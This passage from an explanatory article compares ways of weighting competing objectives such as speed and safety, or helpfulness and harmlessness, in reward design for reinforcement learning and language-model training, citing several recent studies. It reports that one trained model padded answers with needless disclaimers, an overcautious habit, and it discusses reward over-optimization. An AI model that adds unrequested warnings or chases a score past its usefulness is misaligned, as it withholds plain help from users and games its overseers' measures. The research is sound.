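The method also assumes that the designer judged correctly wherever the tests involved a trade-off. If a manager who gives too little weight to avoiding crashes watches the software trade safety for speed and is satisfied, that satisfaction counts as evidence for the wrong weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work.

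### Making the exact weight matter less

Instead of finding the right weight, a designer can choose a formula that does less damage when the weight is wrong. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow one from economics:

(x^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

γ sets how quickly returns diminish. At γ = 0 there are no diminishing returns, and at γ = 1 the formula becomes ln x.

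In the earlier example of a $1 million budget, speed and safety are equally important and both have logarithmic returns. Suppose the proxy uses the same logarithmic formula for each value but gives speed ten times the weight of safety.

| γ in the proxy | Share spent on safety | Share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 80% |
| 1 | 9% | 43% |
| 2 | 24% | 15% |

With any γ above zero, safety always gets some money, because the gain per dollar grows without limit as spending on it approaches zero. Diminishing returns kept Armstrong's robot returning to both squares for the same reason. But a high γ also weakens the effect of correct weights. If speed is four times as important as safety, a proxy with the right weights and γ = 2 gives speed two thirds of the money instead of four fifths, which wastes 4% of the budget.

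The version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used on language models offers less protection. A score above a chosen threshold counts as

ln(score − threshold + 1)

while a score below it counts as β × (score − threshold), a straight line. They set β to 2, so a bad score counts double but the slope never becomes infinite. If helpfulness has ten times its proper weight, an answer that gains 1 point of helpfulness and falls 4 points below the harmlessness threshold still comes out ahead, by 10 to 8.

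Researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. A larger model then compared the first model's answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the two untransformed scores.

| Change to the harmlessness score | Win rate, harmlessness | Win rate, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold, double penalty below | 75% | 52% |
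| Double penalty only | 65% | 60% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 7% |

Win rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the harmlessness comparisons. The model trained on the plain sum learned to pad its answers with disclaimers, such as saying it was not a doctor when someone asked for ideas about what makes up a culture.

On average, the double penalty alone did almost as well as the full transformation. The logarithm alone made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering. So the experiment supports penalising very bad scores more heavily, but it is poor evidence that diminishing returns help by themselves.

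### Setting a minimum instead of a price

The company can also tell its software to maximise speed while spending at least $300,000 on safety. The software then no longer uses a weight on safety, so a tenfold error in that weight has no effect. It spends exactly $300,000 on safety, and the company wastes 8% of its budget.

The minimum can be wrong too. If the best amount to spend on safety is $500,000, setting the minimum at $50,000 wastes 56% of the budget, more than the 43% lost to a tenfold weight error under logarithmic returns. A minimum is better than a weight if people know more about what is acceptable than about how much of one value to give up for another. Many people could say how many crashes a year are too many without being able to say how many minutes avoiding one is worth.

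Training usually enforces a minimum through a weight that adjusts automatically, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight on safety rises while safety is below the minimum and falls when safety is above it. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the multiplier for a language model's limit on harm rose until the model met the limit, then fell. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful but also more harmful, so the trade-off between the two values now depended on the choice of limit instead of the choice of weight.

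In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), each question had two candidate answers, and the system maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. Helpfulness began 0.239 points below the minimum and ended 0.0006 below it, while the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On questions outside the training set, the system met the minimum. Both scores came from learned reward models, so they show that the constraint worked as intended but not that people would prefer the results.

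*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies minimums directly to people's comparisons, without training reward models first, and reports that its 1.3-billion-parameter models outscored the alternatives. Designers can also combine minimums with weights, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), which sets minimums for some objectives and keeps user-given weights for the rest.

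A minimum average score can still allow rare disasters. If nine answers score 10 for safety and one scores 0, the average is 9, which is above a minimum of 8. Penalizing low scores more steeply, answer by answer, would give the bad one more weight. Grouping the criteria in a rubric has the same advantage, because the grouping applies to each answer separately.

Training can raise a score when it is below a target and lower it when it is above, which stops a model from pursuing the score past the point where it is useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to do this with several reward models. Developers first let a model maximise a reward and find the point where a more trusted judge stops rating it higher. They then train a new model to reach that point, with weights that can turn negative if it overshoots. Developers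 don't have to choose the weights by hand, but they do need the trusted judge.

### Changing the weights during training

Most dynamic weighting methods respond to how well a model is learning. Lu and colleagues use two such methods. One keeps the weights people chose and increases the whole reward when the model finds a better combination of results. The other assumes no stated preferences and raises the weight on an objective if learning it also helps with the others, or if the model still has a lot to learn about it.

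With one training algorithm, this second method matched the 83.6% accuracy of the best fixed weights on mathematics problems and cut the average answer from 831 tokens to 650. Across three algorithms, it reached its best results about 6 training steps sooner, out of roughly 70. It gained little on two other models, for which shorter answers meant lower accuracy.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found that this method made each training step take 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, so needing slightly fewer steps probably wouldn't save time. Their cheaper method sets each weight in proportion to

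standard deviation of the scores ÷ average score

for the model's current answers. If correctness scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.018, the ratio is 2%. If formatting scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, it is 80%, and formatting gets 40 times the weight.

This added less than 3% to training time. Compared with equal weights under GRPO, it raised accuracy at using software tools by 1 percentage point for a small model and by 0.1 points for a model twice the size. On summaries, it raised the total score for quality and conciseness from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. He and colleagues tested it only with two rewards at a time.

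Varied scores show that a model can learn something from its current answers, but not that people care about the difference. If every answer is equally unsafe, the safety scores have no spread, so a method that sets weights automatically from that spread gives safety almost no weight. He et al. leave priorities to separate fixed weights, which multiply the automatic ones. If the fixed weights make speed ten times too important, multiplying them does not remove that error.

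*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds more human judgment by having designers set a base weight and a target for each reward. During training, a reward's weight rises if the model is far below the target or seems likely to fail, and falls if other rewards measure much the same thing. Senior physicians, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, reviewed answers to 100 hard medical questions. They found 9 severe errors from the model trained this way and 21 from a model trained with a method that forces every reward to contribute equally.

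This is good evidence against forcing equal contributions. It is weaker evidence for automatic weights in general, because the physicians didn't assess a model trained with ordinary fixed weights. The designers also set the targets and base weights, so any mistake in their priorities would carry over.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, worry that methods for handling several objectives can distort the weights users ask for. Their method resolves conflicts between objectives while respecting those weights, and they report better trade-offs on summarisation and safety with three model families. Because it follows whatever weights the user gives, it doesn't correct wrong ones. It helps when the user's weights are right but training fails to follow them, which is a real problem given how far stated weights can differ from effective ones.

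### Applying the weights after training

Even a correct weight can do harm if developers apply it during training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied models that classify images. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so developers often train such models with a heavier penalty for missed cases. Autor and colleagues supposed that one kind of error was 99 times as costly as the others and trained some models with that penalty. They trained others neutrally and adjusted the predictions afterwards. With two classes, a model that gives pneumonia a probability of q would then report

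99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

They scored both kinds of model on the weighted penalty, where lower is better. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted during training | Weighted afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Cats in a 10-class photo set | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees in a 100-class photo set | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

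Models trained on the human's own error costs did worse, measured by those costs, than models trained neutrally and adjusted afterwards. The weights still mattered, because weighted training beat neutral training without any adjustment. The final decisions improved less than the predictions did. Adjusting afterwards raised a measure of the decisions' usefulness by 6% for pneumonia, but did not raise it for two of the other chest X-ray conditions.

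Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn how likely each disease is as well as choose what to report. A lopsided penalty gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With the 99-to-1 penalty, the best report is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. A model that can't tell these X-rays apart can report something in between and incur little extra penalty.

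Suppose half the X-rays in a group have a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and the other half have a 50% chance. Learning to tell the halves apart cuts the neutral penalty by 17% but the weighted penalty by only 11%. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because their proportions stay the same. However, Autor and colleagues note that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so it might work better on easy tasks.

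For the delivery company, this suggests training a model to predict crashes as accurately as possible and applying the $50,000 price only when the software compares routes. If the price is wrong, the company can change it without retraining the model.

The results cover only classification, and a language model writing a long answer has no short list of probabilities to rescale. *Preference Orchestrator* describes models that can take the weights as an input along with the question, so users can change the weights without retraining. Such a model still has to learn during training how to respond to different weights.

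### A new term needs a weight too

All these methods take the list of values as given. Asking people about trade-offs between minutes and crashes doesn't show how much they care about noise, and a minimum for safety doesn't protect a value that nobody has listed. Whoever adds a missing value also has to decide how much it counts. If the delivery company adds crashes at $500 each, its software still selects the dangerous plan.

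Giving the new term too much weight can do more harm than leaving it out. In the content feed, giving one value ten times its proper weight lowered the total more than omitting two values did.
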